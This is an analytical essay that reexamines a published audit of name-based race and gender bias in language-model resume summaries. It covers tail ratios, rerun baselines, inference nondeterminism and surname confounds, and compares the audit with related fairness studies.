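The agreement between the agency and subjectivity scores is also limited evidence that either is right. In the three open models, pairs of groups with larger average agency differences almost always have larger average subjectivity differences too, with a correlation of 0.99. In individual comparisons, the correlation is only 0.33 to 0.40. Neither score changes if the sentence doesn't, so the high correlation could arise because some name changes lead to more rewording than others.

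### Which group the extremes favor

Nghiem and colleagues also split each tail by direction. The positive tail is the share of comparisons in which the first group's score is higher by more than the cutoff, and the negative tail is the share in which it is lower by more than that. In the invented example, the positive tail is 5% (one difference, +0.36) and the negative tail is 10% (two differences, −0.31 and −0.52).

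They summarize the two tails in a measure called NetDirCond, but describe it in two ways. The text defines it as the positive tail minus the negative tail, a share of all comparisons that equals −0.05 in the example. The table captions describe it as conditional on tail events, which means dividing that difference by the total tail to get a share of the extreme comparisons, −0.05 / 0.15 = −0.33.

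The published numbers fit the second description. For Llama's agency scores, the group figure for Asian female names is 0.032. Four of the seven pairs behind that figure appear in the list of highest ratios, and their plain differences average 0.003, while their conditional differences average 0.036. If the group figure were a plain difference, the plain differences for the other three pairs would have to average about 0.07. The total tail rates for those three pairs are below 0.08, so nearly every extreme comparison in them would have to favor the Asian female name.

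Read this way, 0.032 means that 51.6% of extreme comparisons favored the Asian female name and 48.4% favored the other name. The most lopsided agency result in any model is −0.047, for white female names in Qwen, or about 48% to 52%. This pattern, in which large differences occur about equally often in both directions, is symmetric instability. The extremes slightly favor white female names in GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, and slightly disfavor them in Llama and Qwen.

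A small directional disparity is still possible. Qwen's figure for white female names, −0.047, is based on about 12,900 extreme comparisons. It would be about five standard errors from zero if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because each summary for a white female name appears in seven comparisons. Nghiem and colleagues report no significance test for this measure, so it isn't clear whether the disparity is real.

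### Differences that fall exactly on the cutoff

By definition, no more than 5% of same-name differences can be larger than their own 95th percentile. For Qwen's subjectivity scores, the rate calculated from the published figures is higher. The top pair, Asian male and Hispanic female names, has tails of 0.056 and 0.060, which add up to 0.116, and a ratio of 1.440. Dividing 0.116 by 1.440 gives a same-name tail rate of 0.081. The same calculation for the other nine published pairs also gives about 8%.

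The likely cause is ties, since Qwen's cutoff is 0.333 and many differences are probably exactly one third. The source code quoted in the blog post *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?* shows how this can happen. TextBlob averages only the words on its list, and a short sentence may contain only one or two of them, so some scores recur often. For example, the word "particular" has a subjectivity of exactly one third. If it is the only listed word in one sentence and the other sentence has none, the difference is also one third.

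The 8% figure makes sense if Nghiem and colleagues counted differences equal to the cutoff as well as those above it. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic could have a similar effect by pushing some differences that equal the cutoff just above it. In either case, at least 3% of Qwen's same-name differences would have to equal the cutoff.

The ratio can change considerably depending on whether differences equal to the cutoff (ties) are counted. In the invented example, suppose the same-name difference of 0.12 had been 0.20, and the across-group difference of +0.18 had been +0.20. The cutoff would still be 0.20. If only larger differences count, the tail rates are 15% across groups and 5% for the same name, and the ratio is still 3. If ties count too, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio falls to 1.33. An auditor who counts ties across groups but assumes that the same-name rate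 is 5% would get a ratio of 4.

It is safest to apply the same rule to both kinds of difference, and to measure and report the same-name rate instead of assuming it. Nghiem and colleagues appear to have divided by the measured rate, since Qwen's ratio would otherwise have been 2.32 instead of 1.44. But the 1.44 ratio describes roughly the largest 8% of differences, so it isn't directly comparable with ratios for the largest 5%. Recalculating it without the ties would require the individual scores.

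Gemma's subjectivity score didn't change in 94.8% of reruns, so the 95th percentile cutoff is among the smallest changes, at 0.042 compared with 0.600 for GPT-4o-mini. Almost any change in Gemma's score therefore counts as extreme, and its highest ratio, 1.98, mostly shows that the score changes about twice as often when the name changes. Nghiem and colleagues caution that this ratio is based on a small signal.

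Agency scores have fewer ties because the classifier can return almost any value between 0 and 1. Differences of zero are still common, since 77% of Gemma's agency scores and 28% of GPT-4o-mini's were identical in both runs. But every agency cutoff is well above zero, and the published agency tails imply same-name rates close to 5%.

### Length, sentiment, topics and facts

Nghiem and colleagues also found that sentence length in the summaries, like total length, differed only trivially between groups, by at most 0.34 tokens. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program that rates the tone of a text from −1 to 1, and average scores differed between groups by no more than about 0.01.

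To compare topics, they trained a classifier to sort the first three sentences into the four types of task used to build the resumes. The share of sentences in any category differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between groups, although several of these differences were statistically significant. A chi-square test on the sequence of topics across a summary found no difference. However, its test statistic was 0.00 for all four models even though the shares differed slightly, which is odd for this kind of test, so the results for individual sentences are better evidence.

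All of these tests compare group averages or totals. Agency would look equally stable by those measures, because the mean signed difference is never more than 0.002 among the ten highest pairs in each model. Nghiem and colleagues report no tail ratios for length, sentiment or topics, so names might produce rare, large changes in those features too.

They checked the factual sentences with MiniCheck, a program that estimates the probability that a resume supports a sentence. For each matched set, they took the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight probabilities. On average, the gap grew from the first sentence to the third:

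| Model | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Llama | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Qwen | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Most probabilities stayed above 0.5, the program's usual threshold for support, so Nghiem and colleagues treat the changes as minor. One of the researchers reviewed 50 third sentences that had scored below 0.6. Forty were acceptable paraphrases, seven added some favorable framing, and three contained unsupported claims. Two language models classified the sentences similarly.

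These gaps don't show how much of the variation comes from names, because there is no equivalent figure for reruns. GPT-4o-mini has the largest gaps, but it is also the model whose agency and subjectivity scores barely change when the name changes.

Word overlap does have a rerun comparison, and its results complicate the conclusion that the effect comes mainly from the fourth, evaluative sentence. In that sentence, overlap was lower for different names than for reruns by 0.050 for Qwen, 0.052 for Gemma and 0.056 for Llama. In the third sentence, which is meant to be factual, it was lower by 0.070, 0.056 and 0.057, so names changed the wording there at least as much. The researchers didn't report agency or subjectivity for the third sentence, so it isn't known whether those scores would also have a heavier tail.

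### Resumes with the most extreme differences

Some resumes produced extreme differences more often than others. To find out which, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts whether something happens, for each of the four language models and both scores. That makes eight regressions, covering 57,808 combinations of resume, posting and language model. The results are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each characteristic, holding the others fixed:

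| Characteristic | Range of odds ratios | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs on the resume | 1.17 to 1.58 | 5 of 8 |
| Match between resume and posting | 0.78 to 1.06 | 5 of 8 |
| Length of resume | 0.72 to 1.06 | 5 of 8 |
| Length of posting | 0.96 to 1.05 | 0 of 8 |

An odds ratio of 1.58 means that the odds of an extreme difference are 58% higher for a resume with one standard deviation more jobs. Extreme differences were more common for applicants with more jobs in all eight regressions, and usually less common for resumes that matched the posting more closely. A longer work history may give the model more to choose from when it has only one sentence to explain why someone fits a job, but the regressions don't test this.

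The result for length is harder to interpret. Every job on these resumes has four tasks, so a resume with more jobs is nearly always longer. Among resumes with the same number of jobs, the longer ones mostly have more words in their task descriptions. When two predictors are this closely related, a regression often gives them opposite signs, and neither estimate is very reliable on its own.

A second set of regressions used 3.2 million comparisons between pairs of names. Name length had no effect. Two names of the same race but different genders were less likely to produce an extreme difference than two names that differed in both (odds ratios from 0.70 to 0.99), although same-race names also share a surname. Names of the same gender but different races had odds ratios close to 1 (0.94 to 1.00).

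The first set of regressions predicts where extreme differences occur but does not show whether names cause them. If a resume's summaries vary across different names, they may vary just as much when the name stays the same.

Score differences between names may also depend on occupation. For each model and score, Nghiem and colleagues ranked broad job families by how widely scores ranged across the eight names. They describe the top five as mostly jobs that involve leadership, decisions or personal judgment, and say the pattern holds across models. But 15 of the 19 job families, including transportation and equipment repair, appear in at least one of the eight top-five lists.

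## What should count as ordinary variation within a group?

The tail ratios in the resume audit compare name changes with reruns of the same prompt. The baseline could instead be a swap between names from the same group, or a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding a blank line. The choice affects the ratios because each baseline includes different causes of variation.

### Three baselines

| Comparison | Possible causes of a difference |
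|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | Chance and computing conditions |
| Same prompt with an irrelevant edit | Those causes, plus sensitivity to small edits |
| Another name from the same group | All of the above, plus associations with the particular names |
| A name from another group | All of the above, plus the difference between the groups |

Comparing name changes with reruns shows whether an applicant's result depends on the name. To find out whether it depends on race or gender, the auditor has to compare the effect of swapping names from different groups with the effect of swapping names from the same group.

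The tail ratio splits in the same way. Averaged over all 28 pairs of groups, switching to a name from the other group pushed about 8.4% of Gemma's agency differences past the cutoff, compared with 5% for reruns, a ratio of 1.68. Suppose that switching to another name from the same group would have pushed 7.5% past it (an invented figure). Then 1.68 = 1.5 × 1.12, so any change of name would raise the tail rate by half, and a change of group would raise it by only another 12%.

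The distinction matters in resume search. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank resumes by their similarity to a job posting. Each resume had a Black or white, male or female first name and the surname Williams. The researchers changed the first name and counted how many resumes dropped out of the top group. When the new name came from a different group, an average of 46% of the top five dropped out. When it came from the same group and was about as common in a large collection of text, a similar share dropped out.

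An embedding model doesn't sample words at random, so rerunning it on the same resume should give almost exactly the same ranking. If reruns had been the baseline, nearly all of that 46% would have looked like an effect of race or gender.

Similar totals don't rule out a group effect, though, because averaging the two directions of a gender swap can hide a difference between them. In one model, mistral-embed, 63% of the top five dropped out when male names became female, but only 28% when female names became male.

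Seshadri and colleagues also tried irrelevant edits, either replacing ten random characters with ones from neighboring keys or replacing line breaks with spaces. Names usually had more effect than either edit, but in mistral-embed the spacing change alone removed 73% of the top five. An auditor could therefore make the effect of names look large or small by choosing a different edit for comparison. A fair baseline edit should change about as much text as a name does, in the same part of the prompt, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the results.

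Names from the same group are also an imperfect baseline, because they can differ in the age or social class they suggest and in how clearly they signal the group. A large same-group effect can still harm applicants, who can lose an interview because of a name, but it isn't evidence of discrimination between the groups.

Seshadri and colleagues made these checks only for search rankings, so their results don't show how much a written summary would change with another name from the same group.

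### Why identical prompts can give different outputs

Nghiem and colleagues used a different random seed for each of the two runs. At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, because the model always picks the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word), which is called greedy decoding. But the agency score changed in 30% of Llama's reruns and 45% of Qwen's.

Rounding is the usual cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

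Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same batch gives the same result every time. But on a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the answer to a prompt can change with the traffic.

These tiny differences affect the text only when two tokens have almost equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Out of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, all of them among the 4.3% where the top two scores were closest. None changed when the model processed the same text alone a second time.

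The number format also matters. In another test of the same size, 320 choices changed with bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format. Only 45 changed with float16, which keeps more digits, and none with 32-bit numbers.

One changed token can change the rest of a text, so even a low rate of token changes can alter many outputs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a fine-tuned version of the model 256 math problems in bfloat16. About one token in 155 changed between the two batch sizes, but 54% of the answers differed somewhere. We would expect this for answers averaging 119 tokens, since 1 − (154/155)¹¹⁹ is 0.54. The resume summaries are similar in length.

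Larger models vary too, including the version of Llama in the resume audit. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran that model at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The length of its answer to the same math problem had an average standard deviation of 124 tokens with bfloat16 and 3 tokens with 32-bit numbers. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 53 and 0.

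A check of only a few batch sizes or text lengths can miss this variation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B. The output was the same when the model processed the prompt alone, in batches of 32 or 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts, but it changed from the 58th token onward in a batch of eight copies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that numerical differences in one model also depended on text length. There were none at any batch size for texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, more than half of the steps showed small differences in batches of 8 or 16, but none did in a batch of 32.

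### When reruns vary too little

A prompt's position in a sequence of requests may also matter. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, sent models pairs of identical prompts at different points in the same run at temperature 0. Depending on the model, only 31 to 46 of 60 pairs matched in number of steps and tokens. But when the researchers repeated one set of 80 tasks, all 80 results were identical to the first run's. Reruns can therefore show no variation even when identical prompts within one run give different results.

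This could have inflated the ratios in the resume audit. The three open models ran on a local server, where the researchers' own requests filled the batches. If both runs sent the prompts in roughly the same order, each prompt would have shared a batch with similar prompts both times, while the eight versions of a resume would have been in different places in the queue. Name changes would then have produced more variation than reruns even if the names had no effect.

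GPT-4o-mini, the only model with a ratio close to 1, ran on OpenAI's servers, where other customers' traffic would have affected reruns and name changes about equally. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models differ in many other ways. Nghiem and colleagues note that they didn't control for batching or for caching, which reuses stored calculations from earlier prompts. Caching could have a similar effect, because a server can reuse more of its work when a prompt is repeated exactly.

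An auditor can avoid the problem by putting two copies of every prompt into the same run and shuffling all the requests. Any effect of batching would then apply equally to reruns and name changes.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server option that makes results independent of batch size, which should make all reruns at temperature 0 identical. The option slows the server by about 34% on average, compared with 62% for an earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. With identical reruns, the cutoff would be zero and the tail ratio would require dividing by zero. The size of the rerun baseline at temperature 0 therefore depends on the server as well as the model. Variation among names from the same group would still provide a usable baseline.

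### Race, surname and the amount of text changed

Even a perfect set of reruns wouldn't show how sensitive a model is to small edits, because the prompt stays the same. A ratio above 1 could mean that the model responds to race or gender, or only that its output shifts slightly whenever a word in the prompt changes.

Nghiem and colleagues argue that the demographic contrast matters, not the surface form of the names. They base this on regressions on pairs of names, in which same-race pairs had fewer extreme differences (odds ratios from 0.70 to 0.99) and name length had no effect.

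The result for race could also come from how the names were chosen. Each race had only one surname (Yang for Asian names, Washington for Black, Vazquez for Hispanic and Schwartz for white), so two names of the same race differed only in the first name, while two names of different races differed in both first name and surname. If each changed word made an extreme difference a little more likely, same-race pairs would have lower rates of extreme differences even if the model ignored race.

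The result for length makes it unlikely that a switch from a short name to a long one is responsible, but it doesn't rule out the number of words changed, how common the names are or how many tokens the model splits them into.

In each of the three open models, none of the ten pairs with the highest tail ratios for either agency or subjectivity combines a Black name with a white or Asian one. If only the number of changed words mattered, we would expect such pairs to appear about as often as other mixed-race pairs, so the particular names seem to matter. But every comparison between Black and white names also compares the surnames Washington and Schwartz, so we can't use these lists to separate the effect of race from that of the surnames.

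Changing the first name alone may also have an effect. If we apply the lowest reported odds ratio, 0.70, to Gemma's average agency tail rate, about 6.0% of its same-race comparisons would exceed the cutoff, compared with 5% for reruns. These pairs share a race and surname but differ in gender, so the increase could come from gender, from sensitivity to any new first name, or from the batching problem described above.

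No reanalysis of the existing summaries can separate race from surname, because two of the four necessary combinations are missing:

| | Same surname | Different surnames |
|---|---|---|
| **Same race** | In the study | Missing |
| **Different races** | Missing | In the study |

To fill the gaps, an auditor could use several surnames for each race and some that are common in more than one group. Comparing rows within a column would show the effect of race with the same number of words changed, while comparing columns within a row would show the effect of changing the surname. Seshadri and colleagues used the lower left combination in their search tests, since all their applicants had the surname Williams. But a shared surname may weaken the racial signal, so both columns are useful.

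The new test would also need pairs of names that share both race and gender. Each matched set in the resume audit has only one name per group, so it contains no such pairs. For a fair comparison, names within and across groups should be about equally common and split into similar numbers of tokens. Using many names would prevent one unusual surname from determining the result for a whole race.

### Resumes that vary under both tests

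Nghiem and colleagues also examined whether the resumes most affected by name changes are those whose summaries vary most between reruns. For each combination of resume, posting and model, they checked whether any of the eight rerun differences exceeded the cutoff, and whether any of the differences among the 28 pairs of names did. Of the combinations with a name difference above the cutoff, 72% to 88% also had a rerun difference above it, depending on the model and score. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 18% to 21%. They conclude that name changes mostly affect resumes whose summaries are already unstable.

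That may be true, but the overlap would be large anyway, because both measures use the same outputs. Suppose that 15 of the 16 outputs for a resume score 0.90 and the other scores 0.10 by chance. That one output creates a rerun difference of 0.80 and seven differences of 0.80 between names. The resume then counts as extreme on both measures, even if names have no effect. If all extreme differences came from such rare, independent outliers, the overlap would be close to 100%. The 18% to 21% expected for unrelated measures is therefore too low a benchmark.

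The published agency figures show how closely the two measures are linked:

| Model | Extreme rerun difference | Extreme name difference | Share of the latter that also had an extreme rerun difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21% | 26% | 82% |
| Llama | 21% | 27% | 78% |
| Qwen | 21% | 29% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 29% | 72% |

For Gemma, 26% of combinations had an extreme difference between names, and 82% of those also had an extreme difference between reruns. About 21% of all combinations were therefore extreme on both measures, which matches the share with an extreme rerun difference. So almost every combination that varied greatly between reruns also varied greatly between names. Across all four models and both scores, the same calculation puts the share of combinations with extreme rerun differences that also had extreme name differences at 98% to 102%, with rounding explaining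 the values above 100%. The reported overlap is therefore little more than the rerun rate divided by the name rate, such as 21/26 for Gemma.

The remaining 12% to 28% of cases have an extreme name difference but no extreme rerun difference. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that in these cases the name change may destabilize summaries that were otherwise stable. But for agency, this share is largest in GPT-4o-mini, where names have almost no effect on the tail rate, and smallest in Gemma, where names have the largest effect.

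A more likely reason is that there are 28 pairs of names and only eight reruns, so name differences have more chances to exceed the cutoff. If names had no effect and scores were independent and normally distributed, at least one of the eight rerun differences would exceed the 95th percentile about 34% of the time, compared with about 51% for at least one of the 28 name differences.

An auditor could run a better test on the existing data by calculating rerun differences from four of the eight names and name differences from the other four, so that no output counts toward both. If the two measures still overlapped more than expected by chance, that would be evidence that some resumes are unstable regardless of the name.

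This also affects a proposal by Nghiem and colleagues that employers rerun prompts with the same name to find unstable cases for human review, without needing to know anyone's race or gender. They say this would catch about three-quarters of the high-risk cases, but that figure comes from reruns under all eight names, and an employer has only the applicant's real one. By definition, a single agency rerun exceeds the cutoff about 5% of the time, while 26% to 29% of combinations had an extreme name difference. One rerun per applicant could therefore catch at most 17% to 19% of those combinations.

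### Other cues and prompt formats

A name is only one way to signal a group, and other cues can lead to different conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue in 14.8 million prompts asking Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts gave the user's name, stated the user's race or gender, included an earlier conversation with someone from the group, or used African American English.

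For every question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the average answer compared with the same question without a cue. They then calculated how closely these changes matched across questions. The results for race were:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
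| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue influenced the pattern of answers more than the group it signaled did, and it also affected conclusions about bias. Answers to Black and white users usually differed little on average when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, but they often differed when it was dialect or stated identity. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favorable answers than white users with some cues and less favorable answers with others.

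The correlations may exaggerate the contrast. Each one compares two sets of changes measured against the same no-cue answers, so random variation in those answers raises the correlation. Each question also had 200 versions for each list of names but only one in dialect, and random variation in that one version would lower the correlation. This difference in averaging can't fully explain the contrast, because earlier conversations also had 200 versions per question and still correlated only moderately with the other cues.

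The high correlation between results for Black and white names also shows why the baseline matters. For both groups, the researchers added a line about the user's name to a prompt that had none, so part of the change in the answers may be a response to the extra line, whatever name it contains.

Prompt format can matter just as much. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models questions from two fairness tests in 22 formats. The formats combined 11 ways of presenting the answer choices, such as letters, numbers or bullet points, with a request for the reasoning either before or after the answer. Each model answered five times in each format.

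For BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, format explained a median of 54% of the variance in one bias score and 61% in the other. For the second test, which measures whether models recognize when groups should be treated differently, the medians were 91% and 85%. With 22 formats and five runs each, chance alone would give about 19%. These percentages don't show how large the changes were, because even a small effect of format can explain most of the variance if a score hardly varies between reruns.

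Some of the changes were large enough to matter. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GLM 4.7 Flash's score on one set of questions about race and ethnicity ranged from 0.008 to 0.109 depending on the format. For questions about physical appearance, the score was 0.122 in one format and −0.002, which is practically zero, in another. The model therefore appeared biased in one format and unbiased in the other. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold difference and a change of direction, which makes too much of the exact value of a score so close to zero. In some categories, the same model could also rank near the top or the bottom depending on the format.

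The wording of a demographic label can also create a misleading difference. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then inserted words for different races into otherwise identical sentences. Most of the models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than the average for all groups.

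The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility toward white people. They suggest that writers often mention race when someone isn't white but leave it out when someone is, so "white president" is a less familiar phrase than "Black president". The models may be responding to the unusual wording. This is still a hypothesis, but it illustrates how swapping labels may not be an equal change, even when each label is a single word.

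The resume audit used one prompt format and signaled race and gender only through names. Its tail ratios might differ with another format or another kind of cue. An auditor could check this with fairly little work by repeating the test on a sample of the resumes with a few different prompts, and calculating a new rerun baseline and cutoff for each prompt.

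## Are the differences really concentrated in the extremes?

Nghiem and colleagues recalculated their tail ratios with five cutoffs, from the 50th to the 99th percentile of the same-name differences. From the 90th percentile upward, the ratios for the three open models held steady or rose. This shows that the ratios above 1 don't depend on using the 95th percentile as the cutoff. The researchers also conclude that the effect of names is concentrated in the tail, but this doesn't follow, because a steady or rising ratio can also appear when a name change affects small and large differences alike.

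### Three ways for differences to grow

Suppose first that growth is uniform, so that changing the name makes every difference 20% larger than it would have been in a rerun. If the same-name differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 5% of them are larger than 1.96 in absolute value. After uniform growth, a difference exceeds 1.96 if it was originally above 1.96 / 1.2 = 1.63, and 10.24% of them were. The tail ratio at the 95th percentile is therefore 10.24 / 5 = 2.05. The same calculation gives 1.15 at the 50th percentile and 3.18 at the 99th. The ratio rises because the density of a normal distribution falls proportionally faster farther from the mean, so lowering the threshold by a sixth increases the share of differences above it by a larger factor when the threshold is higher.

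Some distributions thin out more slowly, such as those with a power-law tail, where the share of differences larger than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α. If every difference grows by 20%, the tail rate at every cutoff is multiplied by 1.2 to the power α, which is 1.73 if α is 3. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, state the general rule that if a tail only approaches a power law, the ratio of the new tail rate to the old approaches a constant as the cutoff rises.

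A name change could instead make differences more frequent without making them larger. Suppose 30% of scores change in a rerun and 36% change with a new name, and the changes have the same mix of sizes in both cases. Every tail rate then rises by a factor of 1.2. The mean absolute difference rises by the same factor, because it equals the share of scores that change multiplied by the average size of a change.

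The remaining possibility is a stretched tail, in which only the largest differences grow. For example, we can start with the same normal distribution and double the amount by which each difference exceeds the 90th percentile. The tail ratio is then exactly 1 for all cutoffs up to the 90th percentile, because no difference crosses them, and it rises quickly at higher cutoffs.

| Cutoff (percentile of same-name differences) | Uniform growth, normal | Uniform growth, power law | More frequent changes | Stretched tail |
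|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 90th | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 95th | 2.05 | 1.73 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 99th | 3.18 | 1.73 | 1.20 | 3.48 |
| **Growth in mean absolute difference** | **1.20** | **1.20** | **1.20** | **1.05** |

The differences are concentrated in the extremes only in the stretched-tail case. But at the 99th percentile, its tail ratio is close to that of uniform growth in a normal distribution, and both curves rise from the 90th percentile on. A flat curve is consistent with either a power law or more frequent changes. The bottom row is more informative, because when a tail stretches, the mean absolute difference hardly changes while the tail ratio at strict cutoffs becomes large.

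The variance ratio can't distinguish uniformly larger differences from more frequent changes either. The mean squared difference grows by a factor of 1.44 whether every difference increases by 20% or changes become 44% more frequent.

### Rising tail ratios in older research

Researchers who study sex differences in test scores have dealt with this problem for decades. They use a tail ratio, which is the number of boys above a cutoff divided by the number of girls above it. This ratio compares two sets of scores instead of two sets of differences, but the mathematics is the same.

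Fox and Hill (2021), in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits*, prove that if two normal distributions have different variances, the one with the larger variance dominates both tails, whatever the means. The ratio of its tail probability to the other's grows without limit as the cutoff moves outward. In one example, two equally large groups have means of 100 and 101 and standard deviations of 10 and 11, and the second group supplies about 82% of the top 0.1%. But the result depends on the shape of the distribution. For two Cauchy distributions, which are also bell-shaped but have power-law tails, the ratio approaches 2 if one has twice the scale of the other.

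A difference in means has a similar effect. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, considers two normal distributions with equal variances whose means are half a standard deviation apart. The higher group outnumbers the other by 1.94 to 1 beyond one standard deviation above the lower mean, by 2.94 to 1 beyond two, and by 4.60 to 1 beyond three. The ratio grows even though the whole distribution is shifted by the same amount. Del Giudice also warns that tail ratios calculated from means and variances can be badly wrong if the scores aren't normal, so researchers with large samples often count the cases directly.

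The useful comparison is between the observed ratios and the ones a change in the whole distribution would produce. Hedges and Nowell (1995), in *Sex Differences in Mental Test Scores, Variability, and Numbers of High-Scoring Individuals*, analyzed six surveys of American adolescents and young adults. In the largest single test sample, 73,425 fifteen-year-olds in 1960, boys averaged 0.12 standard deviations higher in mathematics and their scores had 20% more variance. The last column below gives the ratios for two normal distributions with those properties:

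| Part of the distribution | Boys per girl, observed | Boys per girl, if scores were normal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Top 5% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Top 3% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The rise in the ratio up to the top 3% needs no explanation specific to high scorers. But the ratio of 7.0 is well above the normal prediction, so the shape of the upper tail differed between boys and girls, although the ratio alone doesn't show how.

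### What the published tables show

For the resume summaries, the published tables contain enough to make a similar comparison. Nghiem and colleagues give the mean absolute difference in agency scores between reruns, and the same figure for the ten pairs of groups with the highest tail ratios in each model. These are the results for each model's top pair:

| Model | Mean absolute difference, same name | Mean absolute difference, top pair | Growth in mean | Tail ratio |
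|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0249 | 0.048 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Llama | 0.0362 | 0.063 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| Qwen | 0.0536 | 0.077 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0790 | 0.081 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The last two columns nearly match. If names mainly affected the extremes, the mean would have grown much less than the tail rate, as it does in the stretched-tail example.

The small gaps for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini may come from selection, because these pairs were listed for their high tail ratios. Averaging over all ten listed pairs gives a similar result. The mean grows by a factor of 1.87 for Gemma, 1.64 for Llama, 1.42 for Qwen and 1.02 for GPT-4o-mini, while the average tail ratios are 1.88, 1.65, 1.45 and 1.05. Subjectivity scores also show this pattern. For the top pairs, in the same model order, the mean grows by factors of 1.90, 1.74, 1.45 and 1.02, and the tail ratios are 1.98, 1.72, 1.44 and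 1.06.

This is strong evidence against a stretched tail, but weaker evidence that changes are more frequent. If every difference grew by the same factor, the tail ratio could also be close to the growth in the mean, depending on the cutoff. Multiplying all of Gemma's same-name differences by 1.93, for example, would give a tail ratio of about 1.8 at the 95th percentile.

The 95th percentile of the differences between names helps to distinguish uniform growth from more frequent changes. Under uniform growth, it should rise by the same factor as the mean, which for Llama would take it from 0.227 to 0.394. If changes are 1.74 times as frequent but no larger, it should rise much less. The size that 5% of name differences exceed would then be the size that 5 / 1.74 = 2.9% of rerun differences exceed. The tables don't list that size, but they show that 5% of Llama's rerun differences are above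 0.227 and 1% are above 0.451. If the share of differences above a given size falls exponentially between those points, 2.9% are above 0.304, so the 95th percentile for names would be about 0.304.

| Model | 95th percentile, same name | Predicted by uniform growth | Predicted by more frequent changes | Published, top pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.273 | 0.278 |
| Llama | 0.227 | 0.394 | 0.304 | 0.305 |
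| Qwen | 0.282 | 0.405 | 0.335 | 0.342 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.327 | 0.335 | 0.330 | 0.335 |

For the three open models, the published values are close to what more frequent changes would produce and far from what uniform growth would. GPT-4o-mini's differences grow too little for the test to work. Gemma's and Qwen's values are slightly above those predicted from more frequent changes alone, so their changes may also have become slightly larger.

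A new name could plausibly make score changes more frequent without making them larger. It may reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens more often than a rerun does, but once the wording has diverged, the change in the score would depend on the sentence and the classifier, regardless of what caused the divergence. The rerun figures fit this account. GPT-4o-mini's agency scores change about three times as often as Gemma's, but the average size of a change is 0.11 for both models and 0.12 for Llama and Qwen.

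The batching problem would produce the same pattern, because it would make reruns diverge less often without changing how much the diverging summaries differ. Summaries diverge more often when names change than on reruns, but we can't tell from this pattern whether the names are responsible.

The signed mean doesn't show this effect because increases and decreases cancel out. But an auditor who compared the mean absolute difference with reruns would have found it without looking at the tail.

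The tables don't support the claim that names particularly affect the extremes, but large differences still matter. They make up much of the total variation in each of these models, even between reruns. In Gemma, the largest 5% of same-name differences probably account for about two-thirds of the sum of all same-name differences. A 93% increase in the number of large changes could also affect many applicants, whether or not small changes increase by the same percentage.

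### The share of outputs that change

The most direct test is to measure the share of scores that differ at all. If all differences grow by the same factor, or only the largest ones grow, this share stays the same because differences of zero remain zero. If differences become more frequent, the share rises by the same factor as the tail rate.

Nghiem and colleagues report this share for reruns but not for name changes. If the account above is right, agency scores for the top pairs should differ in about 45% of Gemma's comparisons, 52% of Llama's and 64% of Qwen's, compared with 23%, 30% and 45% for reruns. If the shares were close to the rerun figures, the account would be wrong. The researchers have released their data and code, so this should be easy to check.

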